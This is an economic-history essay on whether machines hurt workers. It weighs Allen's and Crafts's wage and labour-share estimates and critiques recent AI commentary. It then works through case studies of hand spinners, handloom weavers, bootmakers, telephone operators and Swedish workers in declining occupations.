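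Some of the difference is about what should count as a gain. A labourer whose real day wage stays the same but who works 325 days a year instead of 250 earns 30% more and has 75 fewer days off. Humphries and Weisdorf call this kind of growth an "Industrious Revolution". It would be a gain for someone who wanted to buy more and finally found steady work, but much less of one for someone who had to work longer to feed a family. Extra days also raise output per worker, and Allen accepts that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from harder work.

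### Wages, prices and the labour share

The claim that owners took the gains is a claim about the labour share. If *w* is the average money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of output and *Y* the quantity of output, the labour share is total wages divided by the money value of output:

labour share = *wL* ÷ *pY* = (*w* ÷ *p*) ÷ (*Y* ÷ *L*)

In words, it is the wage divided by the price of output, divided again by output per worker. The price used is the GDP deflator, which measures the price of everything the country produces, rather than the cost of what workers buy.

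Suppose a worker earns £60 a year and produces 100 units that sell for £1 each, so the labour share is 60%. Some decades later, wages have risen 50%, consumer prices 40%, output prices 20% and output per worker 25%. The worker now earns £90 and produces 125 units at £1.20, worth £150, so the labour share is still 60%. But goods that used to cost the worker £60 now cost £84, so £90 buys only about 7% more than before. Dividing this growth in purchasing power by the growth in output per worker gives 1.07 ÷ 1.25, or 0.86, which would wrongly imply that the labour share had fallen to about 51%.

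In this example productivity grew 25%, but workers can buy only 7% more. The owners did not take the difference. Their income rose from £40 to £60, but if they buy the same things as the workers, they can also buy only 7% more. Both groups sell goods that have become cheaper relative to the goods they buy. That change benefited the customers for the country's products, who may be abroad, and the sellers of the food its workers eat.

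*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020; published in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022) argues that something like this happened in Britain. Crafts had yearly national accounts that were published in 2015, six years after Allen's paper, and included a GDP deflator. He kept Feinstein's money wages and divided them separately by consumer prices and by output prices.

| Growth per year | 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
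|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.43% | 0.31% | 0.92% |
| Wages in consumer prices | 0.30% | 0.15% | 1.01% |
| Wages in output prices | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.99% |

Between 1800 and 1830, the central decades of Allen's pause, wages measured in output prices grew faster than output per worker, so the labour share rose. Crafts estimates that the share fell from 61.0% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800, recovered to 60.7% by 1830 and was 60.2% in 1860. If there was a pause in this sense, these estimates put it in the late eighteenth century and make it short. Allen's 2009 figures instead show the share falling from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860.

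The choice of price index does not fully explain this disagreement. In the formula, *p* times *Y* is national income in money, so with good figures for money wages and money income, the labour share can be calculated without a price index. Allen did this in 2009 and still found a fall, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he used older estimates of money income that the newer accounts revise. Outside evidence favours Crafts. In 2019 Allen himself calculated labour shares from contemporary tables of Britain's social classes and got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. The new series is not precise, however. It shows the labour share rising from 59% to 65% in the 1840s and falling back to 60% in the 1850s, swings that are probably due in good part to measurement error.

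A steady labour share also leaves room for owners to do very well. If output per worker in 1770 is set at 100, then on Crafts's figures workers received 61, owners of capital 17 and landowners 22. By 1840 output per worker was 144, of which workers received 85, owners of capital 41 and landowners 18. Owners of capital, a small minority, therefore gained 24, as much as all workers combined, while landowners lost 4. Part of the capital owners' gain was the return on new investment. Crafts calls the change a redistribution between the old rich and the new rich, which is a fair description of shares, but workers in 1840 would have seen a mill owner whose profits had more than doubled much as Engels described him.

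Crafts thinks wages grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution mainly because productivity did. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and steam contributed almost nothing to national productivity before 1830. He also points to population, which grew 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. He estimates that growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy, but they actually rose by 11.6%. Crafts and Mills go further, arguing that sudden increases in population growth were largely responsible for the slow wage growth.

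### The revisions in the debate about AI

*The jobs apocalypse*, a short history of work (The Economist, May 2026), uses Crafts's results to argue that Engels' pause is a poor guide to AI. It says wages grew slowly, but no more slowly than in the previous half-century, and that they look better when adjusted using the GDP deflator. In its view, the average employer paid workers reasonably fairly, and their real trouble was the cost of food, for which it blames "politicians, not machines", because war and tariffs on imported grain had pushed prices up.

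Crafts provides good support for the point about employers. The conclusion about living standards doesn't follow, because living standards depend on consumer prices, not the GDP deflator. Adjusted for consumer prices, Crafts's own series rises by less than 5% from 1790 to 1830, so families who lived through those years did experience an Engels' pause, whatever its cause.

High food prices partly explain why real wages grew so little. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain, kept prices higher than they would otherwise have been until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Population growth would have put upward pressure on food prices under any tariff. But wheat fell from about 126 shillings a quarter in 1812 to about 64 in 1830, and real wages barely moved. Crafts instead attributes the gap between consumer prices and output prices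 to how cheap machines had made British exports. The price of exports relative to imports fell by more than 40% between 1801 and 1840. On this account, machines helped to open the gap, and foreign buyers of cotton cloth received part of the benefit.

High food prices also cannot explain the fall in wages in the trades that machines took over. Handloom weavers' wages, unadjusted for prices, fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, although the power loom did not cause the whole fall. Crafts calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating", but The Economist leaves this out.

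The Economist's employment figures have the same weakness. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, but the population roughly tripled, and a total cannot show whether people who lost work found it again. The article also says that the mix of jobs changed little until the 1850s, but a national count by industry can stay steady while thousands of families within an industry lose their livelihoods.

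The Economist article quotes Crafts's remark that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" and concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be something new. But Crafts was writing about the labour share, and his reason was that productivity grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution. If AI raises productivity quickly, then by his argument the period is a poor guide to what will happen, whether it is cited to reassure or to alarm. The article partly accepts this. It says the first warning in America would be GDP per person growing by more than 2.5% a year, faster than the leading economy of any period has grown since 1300, together with a jump in profits and weak wages.

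The December 2025 article from ITIF is less careful. To show that workers did not wait half a century for gains, it quotes an *Economic History Review* article on large gains after 1820, without naming the author or date. The wording appears to come from Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's 1983 article, published fifteen years before Feinstein's much more pessimistic estimates. Even if Lindert and Williamson were right, gains after 1820 would not have helped a worker who started in 1790.

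ITIF also cites a study in *Oxford Economic Papers*, evidently Crafts's, as showing that labour's share changed little between 1820 and 1870. Crafts's series runs from 1770 to 1860, and he does find little change over that whole period, but starting in 1820 leaves out the fall in the late eighteenth century. ITIF then says that labour productivity growth rose only to around 0.8% a year by 1860. An earlier ITIF note (2020) attributes this figure to Crafts, but he estimates that output per worker grew 0.92% a year from 1830 to 1860. His estimate for total factor productivity growth, the output growth left after accounting for increases in labour, capital and land, is 0.6% to 0.8%.

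Those errors are small. A bigger problem is ITIF's claim that there was not enough new output for either workers or owners to capture. Output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840, and owners of capital received a good part of it. ITIF also blames war debts and bad harvests for low incomes, even though its article sets out to deny that incomes were low. Its central complaint is still sound. People who say as a settled fact that factory owners took all the gains for fifty years are relying on estimates that newer research has seriously weakened.

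### What the averages leave out

In the *Financial Times* column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor finds the argument perplexing. She writes that the data are patchy and that the setting was very different, with no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Even if historians could agree on how wages behaved then, she sees little reason to expect them to behave the same way now.

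She also borrows an objection from the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that some of the period's bitterest conflicts concerned "issues which are not encompassed by cost-of-living series". He meant health, working hours, child labour, security and independence.

Some of these can be roughly included in the figures. Feinstein tries to adjust for the costs of town life, and the estimates of Humphries and Weisdorf reflect the longer working year, though they count the income from it and not the lost rest. Health is harder to include. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labouring families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. This exaggerates the difference, because fast-growing towns had many more young children, but Manchester's higher wages plainly came with worse health.

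Average household income can hide a loss when children go to work. If a father's wage falls and two of his children take jobs in a mill, the family's income may hold steady. Wage figures also leave out the loss of independence. A weaver who worked at home could decide when to start and stop, and might have accepted lower pay to keep that freedom, but his move to a factory job at a slightly higher wage appears in the figures only as a gain.

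Wage averages are least informative about the workers who lost out. O'Connor gives the example of hand spinners, whose trade disappeared in little more than fifty years. An average wage includes only people who earn wages, so spinners who lost all their earnings dropped out of it. Because they had been badly paid, their leaving could even raise the average.

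## Case histories of trades destroyed by machines

Some historians study one trade at a time to find out what happened to workers whose trade disappeared. Two British cases, hand spinning and handloom weaving, are connected because the machines that put spinners out of work made weavers well off for a generation, and the weavers' high pay then helped make the power loom worth building.

### Hand spinning

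Spinners draw out fibres of wool, flax or cotton and twist them into yarn. In the eighteenth century, British women and children did this at home on spinning wheels, mostly for merchants who brought them the fibre and paid by the piece. They stopped at harvest time and resumed in winter, when farms had little work for them. Humphries and Schneider compare the arrangement to a zero-hours contract in a 2018 article for the *British Academy Review*.

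Nobody counted the spinners, so historians estimate their number from evidence such as how much fibre the country used and how much one person could spin. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*, Schneider estimates that there were about 700,000 around 1770, or 8% of the British population. The historian Craig Muldrew had suggested 10% for England. Adult women made up roughly a third of the population, so Schneider's figure means that about one woman in four was a spinner, whereas Allen describes a majority. Even at Schneider's lower figure, spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming.

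Inventors first built small machines that people worked by hand, such as the spinning jenny. From about 1770 mill owners drove larger ones with water wheels, and later with steam. They mechanised cotton first, then wool and flax, because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine. Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Cheaper yarn sold in larger quantities, but sales could not grow fast enough to keep everyone spinning.

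Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider went through more than 200 written sources for remarks on whether women in a particular place had work, and what kind. Three of them cover many places. Arthur Young, who wrote about farming, toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he reported on. Frederick Eden surveyed the condition of the poor in 1797 and found only a handful of places where women had little work or only seasonal work. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, published 1,563 parishes' replies to a questionnaire. Of these parishes, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 19% seasonal work (some reported both), and 14% no work.

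Young and the commission covered different sets of places, which could by itself produce a change between the two surveys, so Schneider also compares only the places that appear in both. Around 1770 all of these places had work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

This is good evidence that women's work became much scarcer, but it is less clear how much of the change the machines caused. Humphries and Schneider point out that demand for labour on arable farms was also falling. The commissioners were looking for causes of poverty, and only about one parish in ten replied, perhaps those with the most to complain about. Schneider's best answer is that a number of parishes brought up the loss of spinning without being asked. The seasonal pattern also fits the machine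 explanation, because spinning had been the winter work.

Schneider also compares the jobs lost with the jobs gained. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population held factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. He concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have needed another kind of work. That figure compares two dates eighty years apart, so it measures a shortage of jobs, not the number of people who lost work. Schneider says that no exact count of the unemployed is possible. Eden's survey suggests that the damage came slowly in much of the country, since most places he covered still had work for women a quarter of a century after the first mills. A wool spinner who was thirty in 1770 may have had work for most of her life while her granddaughter never had the chance to spin for a living, and the parish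 replies do not distinguish between these cases.

The new jobs were also hard for spinners to take. Factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century, according to Humphries and Schneider. But the early mills stood beside rivers in places like the Peak District, while spinners lived all over Britain. Mill owners wanted many women and children and few men, so if a family moved for the work, the father might not find any. Some owners gave up on recruiting families and took orphans from the parish instead.

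For most families, spinning had been a second or third income. Allen thinks its loss, more than population growth, explains why farm labourers' families in the early nineteenth century lived on potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef. How much each family lost depends on what spinners had earned. Allen believes that by the 1760s their wages were high enough to make even crude machines profitable. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute this and find that spinning was common but badly paid. On their evidence, each household lost less, but the loss fell on households that could least afford it. They also think losing this work made women dependent on men's wages before those wages could support a family, so many families fell back on parish relief.

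### Cheap yarn and the weavers

The mills produced far more yarn than the existing weavers could use. Allen estimates that the number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. This growth is the basis for a more comforting account of spinning. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, historians critical of the factory owners, wrote in 1919 that expanding trade soon absorbed any displaced spinners, mostly into weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson adopt this view, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* repeats it for a general audience.

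The Hammonds' claim that spinners found work as weavers cannot be true of the whole country. Even if all 203,000 additional weavers had been former spinners, they would have amounted to less than a third of Schneider's 700,000. Many of the new weavers were men, and most lived in or near Lancashire. The Hammonds were probably right about Lancashire, where cotton spinners lived close to the new looms, but a woman who had spun wool in Suffolk got nothing from the weaving boom.

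In the best years, by later accounts, weavers worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. In 1806 they averaged 240 pence (20 shillings), while cotton factory workers averaged 121 pence. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93% more than they would have if the pay pattern of the 1770s had continued. He calls the extra a rent, meaning a payment for being scarce.

Allen argues that the rent led to the power loom. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, built the first one in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 without making a profit. William Horrocks patented a better design in 1802, but it passed the thread across the loom only 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged about 65 over the day. Horrocks's loom could still compete because mill owners ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who cost less than hand weavers.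 A machine that stiffened the yarn beforehand also allowed one woman, with an assistant, to mind two looms.

The early power loom could compete because hand weavers were expensive. In Allen's cost model, a standard piece of cloth sold for 300 pence at the time. If weavers had still earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage, as they did in Manchester in 1768, it would have sold for 245 pence. A power loom would then have needed a speed of about 70 to break even, which manufacturers reached only around 1820, and investors would have had no reason to keep Horrocks's early looms running.

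Allen also suggests that without the weavers' golden age the power loom might never have been invented, which seems too strong. He cites the Irish linen industry, where employers kept using hand weavers until the famine of the 1840s reduced the workforce and pushed up wages. This is good evidence that low wages can delay the use of an existing machine, but much weaker evidence that they would have prevented its invention.

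### How much of the weavers' fall the loom caused

By 1820 the average weaver earned 99 pence a week and the average factory worker 124. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that weavers' real pay more than halved, while factory workers' real pay fell by about 10% because their money wages hardly changed as prices rose. In two Lancashire towns, the weekly earnings of a weaving family of six fell by half between 1814 and 1819. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

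Weavers were petitioning for help when officials collected much of this evidence, so they had a reason to make things sound bad, and earnings varied a lot from one weaver to another. But the Hammonds found the same picture in letters from magistrates and others who had no sympathy for the weavers. Historians hardly dispute the collapse itself. The cause is less certain, because of the dates in Allen's figures:

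| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | very few | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |

Weavers' pay fell by 141 pence between 1806 and 1820, and by another 24 pence by 1830. About 85% of the fall came before 1820, when power looms wove at most a tenth of the cloth. The number of weavers also rose by 56,000 in those years. If power looms had been the main cause, manufacturers would have wanted fewer hand weavers, and both pay and numbers should have fallen. The rise in numbers suggests that people were crowding into the trade. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and its high earnings had attracted people for twenty years. After the war ended in 1815, returning soldiers were also looking for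 work. This fits Harley's view that overcrowding and disrupted exports explain the early part of the fall.

If the 240 pence a weaver earned in 1806 included the 93% premium Allen estimates, pay without it would have been about 124 pence, much the same as a factory wage. Losing the premium would account for 116 of the 141 pence lost by 1820, and competition from new weavers would have removed it sooner or later even without the power loom. The loss of the other 25 pence, and the further drop to 75 pence by 1830, took weavers' pay below what had been normal. These figures are rough, because the 93% is an average over 25 years and 1806 may not have been an average year.

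The power loom explains only a modest part of the halving of hand weavers' pay that Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise, but it does explain why their pay never recovered and why the trade had nearly vanished by 1850. Power looms wove coarse cloth first, so they may have pulled down its price well before they reached a tenth of total output. After 1820, all the growth in the trade went to power looms. In an ordinary slump, pay would have recovered as cloth sales rose and some weavers left, but hand weavers now could not charge more than a mill did.

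### Why weavers stayed

Between 200,000 and 250,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s, some of them 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The economic historian David Landes attributed this to "obstinacy", saying weavers did not want to give up their independence for the discipline of a mill. E. P. Thompson described the home life they would have lost. The whole family worked together, with young children winding thread and older ones helping at the loom, and they could talk, sing and choose their mealtimes. A man who went into a mill became a servant in a place people associated with pauper children.

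Before the 1820s, though, hand weavers had few other jobs to refuse. Cotton mills employed about 11,000 weavers in 1820, so at least nineteen out of twenty hand weavers could not have got a mill job even if they had wanted one. The mills also preferred to hire women and children. Spinning, the most closely related trade, was already mechanised, no other industry nearby was booming, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to return to farming. Some mill owners also agreed not to hire workers who had left another local employer.

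Preference may have mattered more after that, as factories of all kinds expanded. It is still hard to explain why more weavers didn't become building labourers, whose real wages in Lancashire rose steadily while the weavers' collapsed. A man of fifty who had spent his life at a loom probably couldn't get heavy outdoor work, and the building trade could not have taken on 200,000 people in any case. Young men could move more easily, so the weavers who stayed longest were probably older, though the figures don't include ages.

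### Ricardo's change of mind

The spinning boom first led David Ricardo to believe that machines did not reduce the demand for workers. In May 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him arguing that they could. Ricardo replied that no machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labour of man". Four years later he wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work labour did, there would be no demand for labour. In his new chapter, "On Machinery", he warned that the same cause that raises a country's net income may "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

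The chapter explains how with an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other goods to pay workers. In a year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. The next year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 profit from the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers instead of £13,000. He is as rich as before, but the money for wages has fallen by more than half. He has no reason to care that total output has fallen, as long as the machine keeps his profit up.

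Ricardo had rejected Barton's argument when he encountered it in 1817, so Acemoglu and Johnson reason that later events, probably the weavers' distress, changed his mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws while weavers were protesting about their pay. In the Peterloo Massacre that August, cavalry broke up a reform meeting in Manchester of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has found exactly when he changed his view.

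The weavers' protests may have made Ricardo readier to reconsider his view of machinery, but it is at least as likely that he came round to an argument he had dismissed too quickly. He was still defending machinery in a speech in December 1819, four months after Peterloo, when weavers' pay had already collapsed. The argument in his later chapter on machinery concerns how an employer pays for a machine, which has little to do with weavers, and several historians of economics have noticed how much it resembles Barton's.

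### When workers gain from machines

Acemoglu and Johnson draw a general lesson from the weavers. An employer decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add, which economists call the marginal product, and not on the average output per worker. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add 10. A mill then makes 1,000 pieces a week with ten people minding machines, and an eleventh would add only 2 because every machine already has someone to watch it. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but an extra worker is worth less to the employer than before.

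A new machine can create work in a related trade, as spinning machines did for weavers, but Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks do more to make up for lost work. Railways, heavy industry and factories with standardised parts needed people for design, repair, maintenance and accounting, but such jobs began to appear in number only in the 1830s and were not widespread until after about 1850. The power loom created few of them. The other condition they give for workers to benefit is bargaining power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together, so they had little means of claiming a share even where output soared. New tasks and bargaining power both increased in the second half of the nineteenth century, and wages rose too.

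The cotton trade is stronger evidence for the first condition than for the second. Weavers had no vote and no legal unions during their golden age, but their pay doubled because manufacturers could not find enough of them. Once there were plenty of weavers, a union would have struggled to keep up pay for work that anyone could learn and do at home. Factory workers are better evidence for the second condition, since their money wages stayed at about 120 pence while the mills became far more productive. But plenty of women and children could replace them, so the supply of workers explains their pay too. New tasks, the vote and stronger unions all arrived after about 1850, so British history alone cannot show which of them raised wages most.

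### How typical the textile trades were

Schneider says that hand spinning was unusual in the share of the workforce it employed and the size of the productivity gain. Acemoglu and Johnson note that in the decades they study, factory machines displaced large numbers of craft workers only in cotton. Both trades are also well known, or in the spinners' case becoming so, because they ended badly. Trades that mechanised without much trouble get less attention. Schneider and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have found other technologies that destroyed many jobs, only some of which led to long unemployment.

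English bootmaking is a useful third case because it was another very large trade that mechanised while the government was taking a full census every ten years. About 220,000 people worked in it in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. A cordwainer could make a whole shoe by hand, and women known as binders stitched the uppers. In the 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. Organised workers kept the new machine out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858. Machine workers could eventually produce more than four times as much as hand workers, and bootmaking moved into factories.

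Hillary Vipond studied bootmaking for her doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. The usual census tables hide the change in the trade because they put everyone who made boots under one heading. Vipond used machine learning to sort the original job descriptions in the 1851 to 1911 censuses by task, and found that 152,000 hand jobs disappeared while 144,000 new jobs appeared for machinists, riveters, foremen and clerks. The total hardly changed because boots became cheaper and people bought more of them. But England's population roughly doubled over the period, so bootmaking's share of the workforce fell by about half.

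Vipond linked individuals' records from one census to the next and found that young men stopped becoming hand bootmakers, but those already in the trade, particularly men, rarely lost their place. She attributes this to slow adoption of machines and persistent demand for handmade boots, according to the abstract of her recent paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026).

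If a career lasts forty years, about one worker in forty retires each year, or 5,500 of 220,000 bootmakers. The hand trade lost an average of about 2,500 jobs a year over six decades, so it could shrink that fast without any dismissals. Handloom weaving went from 188,000 workers in 1835 to 60,000 in 1845, a loss of 12,800 a year, but retirement would have accounted for fewer than 5,000 of those. Most of the weavers who left the trade must have quit or died before the end of a normal career. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace of change mattered a great deal for the bootmakers, and that such a gentle adjustment may be much harder if AI moves faster.

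The women in the bootmaking trade probably did worse. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020), an early report on the research, estimated that the machines had left about 30,000 female bootmakers unemployed and that nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. Most of the new sewing machinists were also women, but they worked mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, and a binder in Devon with a husband and children could not easily move there. These were preliminary counts of jobs, made before Vipond had published any results from linked records. She also counted 110,000 men as displaced, but the linked records later showed that few of them had been forced out. The same could prove true of some of the women, but women are harder to trace between censuses because most changed their surname when they married.

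Any losers among the men were therefore new entrants. A bootmaker's son in 1880 could not count on his father's trade, but wages in the country were rising and he had other jobs to choose from, which few weavers' sons had in 1820. Vipond's results do not show what he went on to earn or what happened to his father's income, because the Victorian census did not ask about pay, and a man can keep his trade while his earnings fall. Employment numbers alone would have made handloom weavers look safe in 1820, when there were more of them than ever.

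## Studies that follow displaced workers through later life

Vipond's linked censuses show whether a bootmaker kept his trade, but not whether he did worse than he would have without the machines. To measure that, economists need a comparison group of similar workers whose jobs the machines did not affect.

Suppose a slump in trade hits two towns, and a machine arrives in only one of them. Weavers' earnings fall from 100 to 80 in the town with the machine and from 100 to 95 in the other. The slump accounts for 5 of the 20 lost in the first town, so the machine accounts for the other 15. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if earnings would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the machine. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether earnings in the two towns followed similar trends before the machine arrived. They can also compare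 weavers with carpenters in each town, in case something else lowered earnings in the first.

Historical comparisons can follow places or, with linked records, individual people. The two approaches can give different answers because a town's new jobs may go to newcomers rather than to the workers who lost theirs.

### The switch to dial telephones

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used both kinds of comparison to study telephone operators, whose trade disappeared almost overnight in one American city after another. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its workforce. Nearly all were white women born in the United States, and most were 25 or younger. About 4% of working women in that group were operators at any one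 time, but as many as 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

Dial telephones let callers make their own local connections. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. A local company spent two or three years preparing for the change, but the "cutover" took a few minutes. Afterwards the company needed operators only for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

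AT&T's regional companies chose when to switch to dial service, so similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switches using AT&T's archives and about 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

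The comparison would be misleading if AT&T had automated where young women were hard to hire, because those cities would have had plenty of other jobs for the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population predicted a cutover far better than anything else they measured. Switchboards became unwieldy as networks grew, because each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one. Young women's employment had also followed similar paths in both groups of cities before the cutovers.

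### What happened to entrants

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city. But the share of these women in work hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, and they were no more likely than before to be in school or married.

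That estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 0.8 and a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the employment figures alone cannot quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman out of work.

The growth of other occupations makes that unlikely. Among young women with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, the share of typists and secretaries by 0.5, and the share of beauty-parlour workers by 0.1. Women aged 21 to 25 mostly moved towards office work that paid about the same. Teenagers moved more towards restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. Entrants as a group were still as likely to find a job, but the youngest had to accept slightly worse jobs.

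Feigenbaum and Gross considered several explanations for the new jobs. Cheaper telephone service can't be the reason, because companies usually raised their rates when they introduced dialling. Electricians and truck drivers did not become more common after cutovers, as they might have if some other technology had been arriving at the same time. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as reinstatement, and suggest that some employers had already wanted such workers but could not compete with the telephone company for them.

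The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the census did not record what tasks people did. The recovery depended on local conditions. In the cities hit hardest at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after cutovers. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also adjusted less well.

### What happened to the operators themselves

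Following the operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. A descendant who knows a woman's maiden and married names can connect two records that a computer would not match. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 others from 1930 to 1940, about one in six of those they started with. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women that family trees tend to miss. For about three-quarters of the operators, they also found comparison women in the same neighbourhood who had other jobs but were similar in age, race and family situation.

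Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from cities that had not. Most operators would have left the job by then anyway, so this was a reduction of about a third. Very few found other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards.

Women who were 26 or older when the census first recorded them as operators did worst. They were about 4 percentage points more likely than their comparison women to be working a decade later in cities that kept manual switchboards, but about 2 points less likely in cities that replaced them. Replacing the switchboards therefore lowered their chance of working at all by an estimated 7 points, or slightly less. For younger operators, the effect was about half as large and, in the most careful comparison, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

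Averages like these understate what happened to the women who wanted to stay. Out of 100 operators aged 26 or older, about 40 would still have been operators ten years later without a cutover, compared with about 27 after one. Of the roughly 13 who lost operator jobs because of the cutover, about seven, or more than half, ended up out of work altogether.

The operators who were still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of similar operators in cities without a cutover. They were 10 percentage points more likely to have switched to a worse-paid occupation, and they were also more likely to have moved away.

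The census did not ask about earnings until 1940, so these figures use the typical pay of each occupation. A former operator who became a badly paid typist counts the same as any other typist. The census also came only every ten years, so a woman who lost her job in 1921 and found a similar one in 1925 would look unharmed in 1930. A survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, gives some idea of what happened between censuses. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, which leaves 27, about a third, in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less.

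### Slower losses in Sweden and the Netherlands

Most occupations decline more gradually than telephone operating did. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) measured how gradual decline affected workers, using Swedish government records that cover the whole population. They added up the earnings, until 2013, of people who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation had fallen by more than a quarter since the mid-1980s. American records separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew, but the later Swedish records often combine such jobs. About 13% of Swedish employees were in declining occupations in 1985, including typists, machine fitters, seamstresses and office telephone operators.

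Workers in these occupations were already more often men and had less education than others, so Edin and colleagues compared people of the same sex, age, schooling, earnings and county. As a check, they compared scores on the ability tests that Swedish men took on entering military service. The two groups scored about the same after these adjustments.

On this comparison, workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years and spent about six months less in work. When Edin and colleagues also compared people in similar occupations and industries, the losses shrank to about 2% of earnings and two months of work. The narrower comparison is fairer because the two groups are more alike, but it leaves out much of the decline because whole families of occupations shrank together. So 2% to 5% is a sensible range for the earnings loss. Losses were similar in occupations where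 Edin and colleagues could identify a machine or program that took over the work, so the range does not depend much on whether technology caused the decline.

One reason the average is small is that many workers, including typists, would have changed occupations even without new technology such as the personal computer. Only 29% of all the workers were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and those in declining occupations were 5 to 11 percentage points less likely to be.

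The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and more than a year of work. A simple economic model in which people switch jobs at no cost predicts the reverse, because the best typists would give up a high wage and might be only average cashiers. Edin and colleagues can explain this only by assuming that switching is costly, and more so for people with less to offer a new employer. A good typist finds another job quickly, while a less skilled one spends longer out of work before accepting a low wage. Registered unemployment and state retraining account for only about a fifth of the working time lost by the lowest-paid third, so the rest must be unrecorded job search, private training or leaving the workforce.

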